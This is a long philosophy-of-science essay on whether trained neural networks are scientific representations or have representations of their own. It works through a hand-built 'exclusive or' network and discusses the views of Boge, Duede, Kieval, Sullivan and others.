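# Do deep neural networks represent anything, or do scientists only represent with them?

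## Two senses in which a neural network may be tied to representation

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by working through examples, a process called training. The trained function then turns new inputs into outputs, for example a photograph into a label, or a chain of amino acids into the folded shape of a protein. Many sciences now depend on such functions. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) reports that in a 2020 contest in predicting protein structures, Google's network AlphaFold2 predicted structures to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases.

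Scientists have long used maps, equations and scale models to make predictions. A common philosophical account is that these work because they represent something, as a map represents a town or an equation represents a swinging pendulum. It is less clear whether a trained network represents anything. The question is also hard to pose clearly, because in machine learning "representation" mostly refers to what goes on inside the network. Someone who asks whether networks represent may be asking whether scientists use them to represent things, or whether a network has representations of its own, in something like the way an animal does.

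### Parameters and activations

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give a unit the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and the bias 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. Their non-linear function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this into an activation of 0.70. If all three inputs drop to zero while the weights and bias stay the same, the sum is just the bias, and the activation falls to about 0.62.

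The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs, so the whole network is a chain of functions. Textbooks write it as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, meaning all the weights and biases. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the error between the network's outputs and the desired ones and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the sixth chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, points out that the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what the layers in between should do, which is why those layers are called "hidden".

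Once training ends, a network's parameters are fixed and only its activations vary from input to input. A weight has the same value whether the photograph shows a dog or a tractor, so it cannot stand for the presence of a dog in a particular photograph, though an activation could. If the weights stand for anything, it would have to be something more general.

### A network small enough to work by hand

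"Exclusive or" is the logical function whose output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. The output has to rise with the second input when the first is 0, but fall with it when the first is 1. One fixed weight on the second input cannot do both, so the best linear model outputs 0.5 for every pair of inputs.

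Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. With x1 and x2 as the inputs, *Deep Learning* gives this solution:

h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0)

h2 = max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The "max" is the non-linear function, which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network has nine parameters. The four weights leading into the hidden units are all 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. These parameters stay the same in every row of the following table, while the activations change.

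| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the sum for h2 is −1, so the max sets h2 to 0. In the bottom row, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0.

It is natural to read h1 as "how many inputs are on" and h2 as "both are on", so that the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. But nothing in the nine parameters specifies this reading. Another reader could take 0 to mean "on" and 1 to mean "off", for both the inputs and the output. The table is the same, but h1 now gives the number of inputs that are off, and the output is "on" exactly when the two inputs agree, which is a different logical function. The first reading also depends on restricting the inputs to zeros and ones. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give h1 = 1, although neither input is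 on.

Other parameters would also work. If h1 is max(x1 − x2, 0), h2 is max(x2 − x1, 0) and the output is their sum, the network still gets all four answers right, but h1 can now be read as "only the first input is on". *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that equivalent solutions exist, that the starting values of the parameters affect which one training reaches, and that training would usually not find such tidy whole numbers.

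One way to make the interpretation of a unit independent of the observer is to base it on what the unit does. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the causal role of an internal state captures its content, at least in some cases. We can easily test the role of h2 on paper. If we hold h2 at 0 while both inputs are on, the output is 2 instead of the correct 0. So h2 corrects the output when both inputs are on, and this is true of the network regardless of who observes it.

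However, the account requires the inputs and the output to have content already. In the toy network they have it only because somebody wrote "on" next to the 1, so the choice between "on" and "off" arises again at the inputs and the output. A network attached to a camera may give more grounds for assigning content. In philosophy, a theory of content explains what makes a state represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the same question about the states of AI models. More generally, Boge worries that being able to describe what happens in a network in meaningful terms does not show that it had that meaning already.

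### Target, content and vehicle

A paper map illustrates most of the terms the debate needs. A walker measures four centimetres between the church and the station on a 1:25,000 map and concludes that they are a kilometre apart. She has reasoned about the map to learn about the town, which philosophers of science call surrogative inference. The town is the map's target. The printed lines are the vehicle, the physical item that does the representing. The content is what the lines convey, for instance that the station is a kilometre north of the church. The map misrepresents the town if its content doesn't match the target, for example if it still shows a footbridge that the council has pulled down.

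*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for people who study the insides of AI systems, applies the distinction between vehicle and content to neural networks. Candidate vehicles are the activations of single units, or directions in activation space, which are patterns across many units. Candidate contents for an image classifier are dog heads, curves and fur. The essay criticises researchers for using the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that early layers contain features such as curve detectors, which places features inside the network. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but sometimes used it for something inside the network. The same ambiguity arises in the toy network if someone calls h2 "the both-on feature", because the feature could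 be either the number h2 or the fact that both inputs are on.

The distinction separates the question of what a network represents from the question of which part of it does the representing. Either question arises only if the network represents something in the relevant sense.

### Being a representation and having one

Boge, a philosopher of science, distinguishes two ways a network could be tied to representation. It could itself be a scientific representation, as traditional scientific models are, or it could have representations, "much in the same ways as humans and other animals do". He makes the distinction mainly to set scientific representation aside, since his paper is about whether networks have concepts, and concepts require representations of one's own. In passing, he repeats his earlier claim that researchers do not use a network's weights and biases to represent anything about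 the system they study. Because that claim is about what researchers do, it leaves open whether anything in the network carries content for the network.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes a similar but not identical distinction. On what he calls the relational conception, which is usual in the philosophy of science, a model represents a target by standing in some relation to it, such as resemblance, correspondence or denotation. On the functional conception, which is common in neuroscience and AI research, representations are mechanisms that have identifiable effects on behaviour or help to reach a goal. Duede thinks it trivial that networks are representational in the functional sense ("of course they are"). He calls it unresolved whether they are representational in the relational sense, and his paper is about that question.

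Duede's relational sense corresponds roughly to Boge's scientific representation, and his functional sense to the representations that a network might itself have. The unit h2 passes Duede's functional test because it has an identifiable effect on the output. Boge expects more from a representation that a system has. He takes from the philosophy of mind the idea that such a state specifies a way the world is, though the world might not be that way. The state must therefore be capable of error, and it is hard to say what would count as an error for h2, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three input combinations. Someone who follows Duede and answers "of course" has therefore not yet answered Boge's question. The relational sense may also apply to more than scientific representation. Duede grants in a footnote that the brain probably represents both functionally and relationally,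 so a state inside a system may also represent something outside it in the relational sense.

### How "representation learning" blurs the two

Machine learning researchers call the transformations inside a network "representations", and the training that produces them "representation learning". The "exclusive or" network is a common example. If one plots the four inputs by the values of the hidden units, h1 and h2, instead of by x1 and x2, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) land on the same point, and a straight line can separate the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0. The caption to this plot in *Deep Feedforward Networks* includes the phrase "learning a representation". Jurafsky and Martin write that one can view the hidden layer "as forming a representation of the input".

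"Representation" here means a recoding of the input in coordinates that suit the last layer better. The recoding loses information, since h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 does not show which of the two inputs was on. No one needs to use it to reason about a target, and no one has said what its content is or what would make it false. Both textbooks write down the weights instead of training the network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) allows that this thin notion has mostly been good enough for building things, and observes that machine learning usually does without an account of what fixes the content.

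A network can recode its input without representing the world. Duede compares this to a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which preserves most of the visual information in the painting but is a photograph of the painting, not the orchard. Similarly, if each layer of a network represents the layer before it, this does not yet show that any hidden layer represents the thing the data came from. The comparison is not decisive, since one can learn a good deal about an orchard from such a photograph, and Duede accepts that information may pass down the chain. He doubts that it does so reliably in networks, because changes to an image too small for people to notice can lead a network to a confident and wildly wrong label. Even where the information survives, he thinks the step from functional to relational representation still needs an argument.

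Duede finds this step in scientific papers as well. In 2018 Jha and colleagues trained a network to predict the formation enthalpy of materials, roughly the energy a compound absorbs or releases as it forms from its elements. When they examined the activations, they found that the first layer seemed to group elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers seemed more related to interactions between elements. They took this to show the power of such networks "to learn essential domain knowledge". In Duede's view, they turned an interpretation of how the model works into a claim about what it contains about chemistry. He objects that this claim assumes the layers had such contents in the first place, though his objection does not show that the network lacks them.

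A related shift occurs in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), which asks whether the representations that emerge in training are "discoveries of genuine patterns or useful constructions". Philosophers have long argued over the same question about scientific theories. But people put theories forward as true, or at least as useful, and no one need do that with a hidden layer. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of the concept across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, advises computer scientists to accept that there are several concepts of representation and to specify which one they are using.

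### Two switches and a lamp

The two questions are independent, as the toy network shows. Suppose a stairwell has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. An electrician writes 1 for "up" and uses the "exclusive or" network to work out what will happen if somebody flips the lower switch. The network is now a scientific representation in a modest way. Its target is the stairwell, an output of 1 means that the lamp is on, and the electrician draws a surrogative inference. Her use of the network does not show whether h2 carries the content "both switches are up" for the network itself, because she could have used the printed table of four rows to the same effect, and nobody supposes that a printed table has representations of its own. If a colleague then rewires the stairwell so that the lamp is on when the switches agree, her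 model becomes false of its target, although the numbers in the network are unchanged.

Now suppose that an engineer builds the same network into the lamp's controller, so that the switches feed it and its output drives the lamp. Nobody is using it to reason about anything, so it is not a scientific representation of the stairwell. But one can ask whether h2 has become an internal representation of the switches, since it varies with them and helps control the lamp. Some will say it has and others will require much more, but either way the controller is not being used as a model. Animals are a less doubtful case of things that have representations. A dog presumably represents where its food is, whether or not a scientist uses the dog as a model of anything.

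Findings about one question can still give people reasons to act on the other. If experiments showed that a state inside a protein network carried content about the distances between atoms, a biologist might well start using that state as a guide to real proteins. That would be a new use, and she would have to check it against the proteins.

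## The argument that researchers do not use weights and biases to represent anything

Boge first argued for his claim about weights and biases in a 2022 paper on whether scientists can gain understanding from networks that predict well. He worried that a network might point physicists to a new phenomenon without giving them the concepts needed to explain it. His claim about weights and biases helps support that conclusion, because he thinks people come to understand a mechanism by reasoning with a model whose parts stand for parts of that mechanism.

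### Which kind of model

The word "model" has at least three meanings in deep learning, and Boge begins by separating them. A network can serve as a crude model of a brain. The training procedure can serve as an abstract model of some aspects of human learning, such as how people form general concepts from examples. The model can also be the trained function from inputs to outputs, which captures patterns in data and extends them to new cases. Boge's claim is only about this third kind of model.

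The restriction matters because a neuroscientist modeling a brain may let a weight stand for the strength of a connection between two neurons. Boge accepts that such readings are possible, but we would learn only about brains from them. The astrophysicists who used a network called SPINN to help find four new pulsars wanted to know about stars. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, likewise sets aside the use of networks in cognitive science as a special case.

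### The oscillator and the network

Boge takes it that a piece of mathematics has no particular meaning until somebody interprets it. His example of a model that people do interpret is the equation for a damped oscillator, which one can write as

d²X/dt² + γ·dX/dt + ω²·X = 0

When the equation describes a ball hanging from a spring, every symbol has a meaning. X is the ball's distance from its resting position, t is time, the derivatives are the ball's velocity and acceleration, γ (gamma) reflects the friction, and ω (omega) reflects how fast the ball would bob without friction. The same equation can describe a chemical concentration or a population size that swings around a baseline, but anyone who uses it that way has to give the symbols new meanings. For the chemical, γ reflects whatever makes the swings die down.

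Boge compares this equation with a network with two hidden units that computes "exclusive or". If we take the inputs to be simple statements, the output is the truth value of a compound statement. If we take them to be the states of diodes in a circuit, the output is the state of a logic gate. So the meaning of the output depends on the meaning of the inputs. The weights and biases have no meaning to change when we switch from statements to diodes, because nobody gave them one. Boge adds that in a network with hundreds or thousands of units, presumably no scientist could work out what each weight represents, or would bother to try. He concludes that a network's interpretation comes entirely from how people conceptualise its inputs and outputs.

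His main example comes from particle physics. Physicists train a network on collisions that they have labelled either as "signal", meaning typical of the particle they are looking for, or as "background". The network then sorts new collisions into the two classes, and an excess of signal may be evidence for the particle. People use physical concepts when they decide which measurements to feed in and what counts as signal, and again when they interpret the excess. No one needs to know what a weight means to do any of this. A computer simulation of the same collisions works in the opposite direction, starting from a description of the particles and deriving data from it.

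In a footnote, Boge imagines an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. If the input numbers are the colours of pixels, the trained function captures the salient features of images. If we decide instead that the same numbers describe atoms in a crystal lattice, the function captures a large-scale property of the crystal, even though its weights have not changed.

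This example supports the conclusion less than it may seem to. Scientists can also move the oscillator equation from a spring to a chemical without changing any of its numbers, so both kinds of model can be reinterpreted. Boge's argument therefore rests on an observation about scientific practice, which is that users of the equation say what γ means in the new setting, while users of the network do not say what its weights mean.

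### Why nobody supplies the missing meanings

Kieval, a philosopher at the University of Florida, explains this practice using the philosopher Michael Weisberg's term "assignment". An assignment specifies which parts of a model correspond to which parts of its target, as a map's legend shows that blue lines are rivers. According to Kieval, scientific communities have no agreed norms for making such assignments to the insides of a network.

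Linear statistical models are different because each coefficient can be interpreted. Suppose a linear model of house prices multiplies the floor area in square metres by 2,000 euros and adds terms for age and location. The 2,000 means that an extra square metre goes with an extra 2,000 euros if nothing else changes. A model with ten thousand such coefficients would be too big for anyone to grasp as a whole, but each coefficient could still be interpreted in this way.

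No parameter in the "exclusive or" network can be interpreted this way, because the effect of each input depends on whether the other input is on.

However, non-linearity alone does not rule out readable parameters. The formula x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 gives the same four answers, and a statistician could read the −2 as the amount by which switching on one input changes the effect of the other. Kieval grants that decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions, are non-linear and usually readable. He thinks networks are hard to read because of a combination of features. They stack many non-linear layers, their units often respond to mixtures of unrelated features, and they can have far more parameters than the data have dimensions. No one who builds a general-purpose network presumes that a particular weight will correspond to something in the target, either. Kieval makes an exception for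 networks whose designers build theoretical knowledge into the architecture, though even there he doesn't think researchers can read off what the internal states mean.

### Models without content and models with false content

Boge calls networks "c-instrumental", where the "c" stands for content. A model is c-instrumental if it can predict well even though nobody has assigned a meaning to most of the elements in its mathematical description. Its inputs and outputs can still have a meaning.

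Philosophers also call a model instrumental when it makes unrealistic assumptions, which Boge labels "r-instrumental". His example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which black and white dots on a chessboard stand for two groups of residents. The residents prefer to have some neighbours of their own colour, and even mild preferences lead to sharply separated neighbourhoods. The model is unrealistic, but every element of it has a meaning. We can therefore ask what would happen in a city if people cared less about who their neighbours were, and change the rule for the dots to find out. A c-instrumental model may predict far more accurately than Schelling's and still have no internal parts that we could reason with in this way. Boge therefore thinks that a lack of content threatens understanding directly, while a lack of realism need not.

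The category is wider than neural networks. Boge also counts statistical models that researchers fit without a background theory, and formulas such as Rydberg's for the light that hydrogen emits:

1/λ = R·(1/n1² − 1/n2²)

Here λ (lambda) is the wavelength, R is a constant, and n1 and n2 are whole numbers with n2 larger than n1. The formula fits the observed wavelengths but does not explain them. It is a slightly awkward example of c-instrumentality, because λ has an obvious meaning and makes up a good part of the formula. Statistical models are awkward examples too, since Boge notes that their parameters usually have clear meanings, such as the most probable value of a quantity or the width of its distribution. He hedges both inclusions. It seems best to treat c-instrumentality as a matter of degree, with large general-purpose networks having a high degree of it.

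A lack of assigned meaning may also be temporary, as it was for the parts of Rydberg's formula. In 1913 Niels Bohr used his model of the atom to explain what they stood for, without changing the formula. He interpreted n1 and n2 as labels for electron orbits and derived R from the mass and charge of the electron and other constants.

### Undefined meaning and opacity

Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen used the idea differently in 2024. He lists five properties that nearly all deep networks share: they are large, continuous, non-linear and instrumental, and they learn from small batches of data in sequence. By "instrumental" he means that a network relies on parameters with no defined semantics. He then asks which of these properties make a network opaque, meaning that experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to an output.

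Søgaard takes a small model that everyone can read, adds one of the properties, and checks whether people can still read it. A small decision tree stays readable even if one of its questions is about a compound variable that matches none of the original inputs. He concludes that undefined semantics is not enough to make a model opaque, but that size is. He also suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is opaque in this way. He argues that a hidden unit is no more mysterious than using "mass" as shorthand for volume times density. Mass is a rather easy example, because physicists already have a concept of it, whereas a hidden unit may combine its inputs in a way that nobody has a concept for.

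Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, takes a different view of small networks. He writes that even when people could inspect a network completely, it is not initially clear what its individual units are doing. He compares this to measuring instruments, whose manufacturers often only partly understand how they work in detail. The "exclusive or" network fits both views. Someone who sees its nine parameters for the first time has no meaning to give the second hidden unit, but can find a plausible one in a few minutes. Søgaard and Boge both accept that the parameters come without a semantics, so their disagreement is over how much that matters.

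### Many sets of weights for one function

A supporter of Boge might want a stronger argument, showing that weights are unfit to represent anything, no matter how researchers use them. The obvious candidate starts from the fact that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

With one hidden layer, the output of a network like the "exclusive or" one is a sum with one term for each hidden unit:

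output = a1·max(w1·x + b1, 0) + a2·max(w2·x + b2, 0) + …

In each term, w holds the unit's incoming weights, b is its bias and a is its outgoing weight. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives two ways to change these numbers without changing the output for any input. The first is to reorder the units, since the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The second is to rescale a unit. For any positive number α, max(α·z, 0) equals α·max(z, 0), so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weight by α without changing the output.

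In the "exclusive or" network, the unit that responds when both inputs are on has incoming weights of 1 and 1, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of −2. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives 10 and 10, −10 and −0.2. When both inputs are on, the unit's activation is now 10 instead of 1, but it still contributes 10 × −0.2 = −2 to the output. The two versions give the same output for every possible input, including fractions.

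Larger networks allow the same kinds of changes to their weights, and others as well. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these changes for many architectures. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, two matrices of weights jointly determine how strongly the network relates one part of a text to another. We can multiply either matrix by any invertible matrix if we change the other to compensate.

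*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general point for networks that use the max function, which engineers call ReLU. If a quantity can change while the function stays the same, it is a property of the chosen parameters, "not of the learned function". The size of an incoming weight is one such quantity. Whether it is 1 or 10 makes no difference to any prediction about a stairwell, so it is hard to see how its size could represent anything about the stairwell.

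### Do ordinary coefficients fare any better?

But the numbers in ordinary scientific models also depend on conventions. If a spring's γ is 0.1 per second, it is also 6 per minute, and scientists don't conclude from this that γ has nothing to do with friction.

An even closer parallel appears if we write the oscillator equation with the mass m, the friction coefficient c and the stiffness k of the spring:

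m·d²x/dt² + c·dx/dt + k·x = 0

Multiplying m, c and k by 10 does not change the motion, so someone who only watches the ball can work out the ratios c/m and k/m but not m itself. Yet m represents the mass, because physicists have decided that it does and because they can take the ball off the spring and weigh it.

We could treat networks similarly, by giving meanings to the quantities that rescaling leaves unchanged and treating the rest as a choice of units of measurement. Rescaling changes a unit's individual weights but not the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, which is −2 in both versions of the unit above. It also doesn't change the point at which the unit becomes active, which in both versions is where the two inputs add up to 1. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) studies conditions under which the function determines the parameters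 apart from reordering and rescaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that these are the only changes that preserve the function for a set of parameter settings with non-zero volume, while other settings allow further "hidden" ones. So the weights of some networks are about as well determined by the function as physical constants are once we have agreed on units of measurement.

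The reply succeeds against the argument from reordering and rescaling. That argument shows only that a single weight's absolute size is a poor candidate for content, which leaves plenty of other candidates. But networks lack an equivalent of weighing the ball, which would be an independent way to check whether a unit's threshold corresponds to something in the target, so the discussion returns to what researchers do.

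### Same answers, different insides

The alternative solution to "exclusive or", max(x1 − x2, 0) + max(x2 − x1, 0), raises a problem that choosing units cannot solve. We can call it the difference network, and the first one, which counts the inputs that are on, the counting network. Their hidden units and outputs compare as follows.

| x1 | x2 | counting network: hidden units | output | difference network: hidden units | output |
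|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that the two networks compute different functions, so no reordering or rescaling could turn one into the other. If the switches in a stairwell were sliding dimmers, the counting network would predict a fully lit lamp with both sliders halfway up, and the difference network would predict darkness. An electrician could check these predictions against the lamp. But if the switches can only be up or down, the networks give the same output in every possible case, and nothing about the lamp's behaviour favours "how many switches are up" over "only the first switch is up" as the feature that matters.

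The existence of a rival network gives us a reason to doubt any particular reading of the hidden units as a description of the stairwell, but no reason to think that they could not describe it. Scientists face the same situation whenever two theories fit all the available data. They normally conclude that the data do not settle which theory is right, rather than that neither theory is about the world, since one of the two may still be right.

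Researchers can interpret even a single trained network in more than one way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to check every possible sub-network. Many sub-networks reproduced the function perfectly, and a given sub-network often had several consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Two different step-by-step procedures for computing "exclusive or" also matched the network perfectly, even when the researchers changed its internal states.

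Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique, or whether it is enough that it helps people predict or control the network. Uniqueness hardly matters when users assign the meaning, just as a mapmaker may draw rivers in blue although green would work as well. It matters much more to someone who claims to have discovered a meaning that was already in the network, since that person has to say why one reading is correct and the others are not.

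### The referee's objection

A referee for Boge's 2022 paper raised the possibility that a network may have developed an internal model of the patterns in the data by the end of training, and that this model could give people understanding fairly directly. In image-recognition networks, for example, researchers can associate particular units, through their activations, with features such as edges and hues, and a large technical literature tries to make such features explicit.

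Boge answers that models are tools that conscious, thinking agents use to know things. He is highly sceptical that present networks are such agents. He says the internal model is "literally nowhere" unless the scientists who use the network construct it themselves. In his view, talk of a model inside the network is a metaphor for the fact that people who interpret the network well may arrive at new models of their own.

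This argument is partly right. A damp patch on a wall may have the exact outline of Iceland, but it is not a map of Iceland until somebody uses it as one. Boge thinks the same is true of a network. If a scientist studies some hidden units and writes down what they seem to compute, the resulting model belongs to her rather than to the network.

But the answer depends heavily on the word "model". The referee could drop the word and say only that states inside the network carry information about edges and that later layers use this information. Kieval, who shares Boge's doubts about weights, describes the transformed data inside a network as representations that the network itself uses, with no human involved. Boge's view of models would rule this out only if we also assumed that any user of a representation must be conscious, and in 2024 Boge acknowledged that philosophers disagree about that.

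Kieval has another answer, which assumes nothing about consciousness. He points out that methods for interpreting a network's internals aim to show that it uses information about some feature of the target, and that this information helps it predict accurately. Such findings explain the network, but they do not by themselves give researchers a representation they can use to reason about the target. If we learn that a classifier relies on edges to recognise dogs, we have learned very little about dogs. Besides, the referee's examples concern activations, so even if they are all correct, the individual weights could still have no interpretation.

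### Three claims about weights

Boge's wording in 2022 varies. He writes that weights and biases are in general not assigned any specific meaning, then speaks of their "apparent meaninglessness", and later calls them "devoid of content". His 2024 wording is more careful, since it concerns only what researchers use weights and biases for. There are three possible claims here, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

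*Researchers do not assign meanings to weights.* This claim about practice seems to be true for general-purpose networks. Boge, Søgaard and Kieval all accept it, and none of them describes a field in which people routinely interpret the individual weights of such a network as features of the target. Some scientists do design networks so that particular weights stand for physical quantities, but since Boge says "in general", these exceptions limit his claim without refuting it.

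The claim that nobody could assign meanings to weights and biases is false in general, as the counting network shows. Suppose an electrician uses the outgoing weight of −2 to stand for the effect of having both switches up, which is to cancel the 2 that the other hidden unit contributes. She can then work out what a weight of −1 would mean. The output would be 1 whenever at least one switch is up, which is how a lamp behaves if either switch can complete the circuit by itself. She has used the weight to represent something, because by changing it she reached a correct conclusion about a different way to wire a stairwell. Kieval thinks it is practically impossible to interpret individual parameters in large networks. His reasons are good, but they do not show that no future method could find meaningful quantities in combinations of weights.

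The claim that the weights have no meaning does not follow from anything that researchers do or fail to do. It follows from Boge's view of models if "meaning" is the kind a scientific model has, which depends on its users, but not if training can give weights a content of their own, for example as knowledge that the network has stored. The width of tree rings varied with the weather long before anybody measured them. Some philosophers would say that the rings already carried content about wet and dry years, and others that they only carried information which people later learned to use. Counting how many scientists had assigned the rings a meaning at the time would not have settled this disagreement.

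## Whether a trained network as a whole represents its target

Even if no individual weight stands for anything, the trained network as a whole might. Suppose a network calculates the height of the water in a harbour from the date and time. The network seems to be related to the tide, but whether it represents the tide depends on what a scientific representation is, and philosophers of science disagree about that.

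### Two families of accounts

Kieval divides accounts into substantive and deflationary ones. On a substantive account, a model represents its target because some objective relation connects them, and this relation explains why we can learn about the target by reasoning about the model. One candidate is similarity, which Ronald Giere and Michael Weisberg defend. A street map, for example, resembles the town seen from above, at least in the shapes of its roads.

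Bas van Fraassen suggests that a representation is connected to its target by shared structure. A map of an underground railway shows most distances and directions inaccurately, but passengers can rely on it because stations that are neighbours on the map are also neighbours on the line. Others appeal to denotation, the relation between a name and its bearer. A dot on the map denotes a station because the mapmaker decided it would. It doesn't have to look like a station.

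Most supporters of these accounts also give a model's users a role. For Weisberg, a model is a structure together with an interpretation. The users' "construal" fixes which parts of the model denote which parts of the target, and it includes the assignments that generic networks lack. Users also decide how good a match they need. For example, a flat map can be good enough for a hiker.

Mauricio Suárez defends one deflationary account of representation, and Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord defend another. Both explain representation through the practices by which scientists draw and justify inferences from a model to the world, without positing a special relation between model and target. On these accounts, once we know what entitles an engineer to infer something about a bridge from a result in her equations, there is no further relation to discover.

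### The melanoma classifier

In 2017 Esteva and colleagues published a network that recognises the skin cancer melanoma in photographs, reportedly better than dermatologists. Michael Tamir and Elay Shech used this network in 2022 to argue that networks can fail to represent their targets, and that this failure can undermine what scientists learn from them. The network works on images of 299 by 299 pixels, so Esteva's team had to resize and distort the original photographs. It also receives each image as arrays of numbers for red, green and blue. Its input therefore looks unlike the dermatologist's photograph, and even less like the mole itself.

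The philosopher Emily Sullivan replies in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023) that this is a problem only if representation requires similarity. She prefers James Nguyen's interpretive view, on which a model represents its target if it licenses true inferences about the target through an interpretive function. This function translates facts about the model into claims about the target.

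Nguyen compares an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with a colour-inverted copy. The ordinary one looks much more like him, but someone who knows about the inversion can draw the same inferences from both, so Nguyen holds that they have the same content. The rule for translating the inverted copy is called a key. If colour values run from 0 to 255, the key subtracts each value from 255, so 200 in the inverted copy corresponds to 55 in the original. Sullivan thinks that resized images and arrays of numbers just need their own keys.

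The photographs show that a representation need not look like its target. Resizing differs from inversion, however, because it loses information that no key can restore. An image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels has 1,440,000 pixels and the resized image has 89,401, so each new pixel replaces about sixteen old ones. The small image can still represent the mole, just as a small-scale map can represent a town without showing its alleys, but it supports fewer inferences than the original.

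A bigger gap in the argument is that it is about the input pictures rather than the network. The resized photograph represents a particular mole because somebody pointed a camera at that mole. The trained network is a function from pictures to diagnoses, and it isn't a picture of anything. Its inputs could be representations without the network itself representing melanoma.

### Networks as toy models

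Sullivan's case for the function itself starts from toy models, which are extremely simple, highly idealised models that scientists take to refer to something real. A standard example is Schelling's chessboard, where moving house costs nothing, there is no institutional racism, and residents care only about having enough similar neighbours. No city is like this, but Nguyen thinks the model still supports a true claim, namely that a city whose residents have a weak preference about the race of their neighbours is susceptible to segregation. Segregation is inevitable on the board, and the key weakens this to the claim that a real city is susceptible to it.

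Sullivan reads the melanoma network in the same way, in two steps. Researchers first use an interpretability method, for instance one that scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. This takes them from the network's weights to features that people understand, such as differences in pigment. They then need a key that connects those features to the disease. The key lets them go from "pigment differences counted heavily when the network classified this mole" to "such differences may indicate melanoma". Sullivan accepts that some of the network's internals may represent nothing, and requires only that some high-level facts about the network translate into claims about moles.

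The translation can go wrong, however. Suppose doctors tended to include a ruler when they photographed a mole that worried them. A network trained on their photographs might rely on the ruler, and the same key would yield the claim that rulers may indicate melanoma. This is true of the photographs but absurd as a claim about skin. To avoid the mistake, researchers must already know that a ruler is not a symptom.

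Sullivan uses the term "link-uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target, and she thinks that this evidence has to come from outside the model. Until scientists have it, the network offers at most a how-possibly explanation, an account of how things could be. She also grants that scientists may not know the right key for a given network.

That concession weakens the claim that such networks already represent their targets. If it is enough that some key exists, nearly anything represents nearly anything. We could write a key that pairs each digit on a page of random digits with a true sentence about moles, but then all the information would come from the key. If somebody must have the key and a reason to trust it, many networks do not represent their targets yet, though they may later. This problem does not arise for the inverted photograph, because we know the key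 before we look at the picture.

Kieval thinks that the comparison with toy models fails because scientists use the two differently. People who use Schelling's model interpret its parts and reason with them, while people who use a network get their conclusions by "brute calculation". Idealising assumptions do not change this, since making an assumption about a target is different from interpreting the parts of a model. He adds that Sullivan's view still relies on a mapping between model and target, which those who build and apply networks do not normally provide.

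This objection is strong against ordinary uses of networks but weaker against researchers who carry out both of Sullivan's steps, because they do provide a mapping. Against them, Kieval has to rely on his other point, that interpretability methods mainly explain the network and may reveal little about its target.

How far networks idealise in the way that toy models do is also debatable. Sullivan finds idealisations at every stage of building and using a network, from the choice of architecture to its use on new data. Her main example is the fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it. She says that using this architecture means assuming that the input variables are causally independent. But the "exclusive or" network is fully connected, and an engineer could use it without assuming anything about whether one switch affects the other. Schelling,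 by contrast, does assume in his toy model that moving is free.

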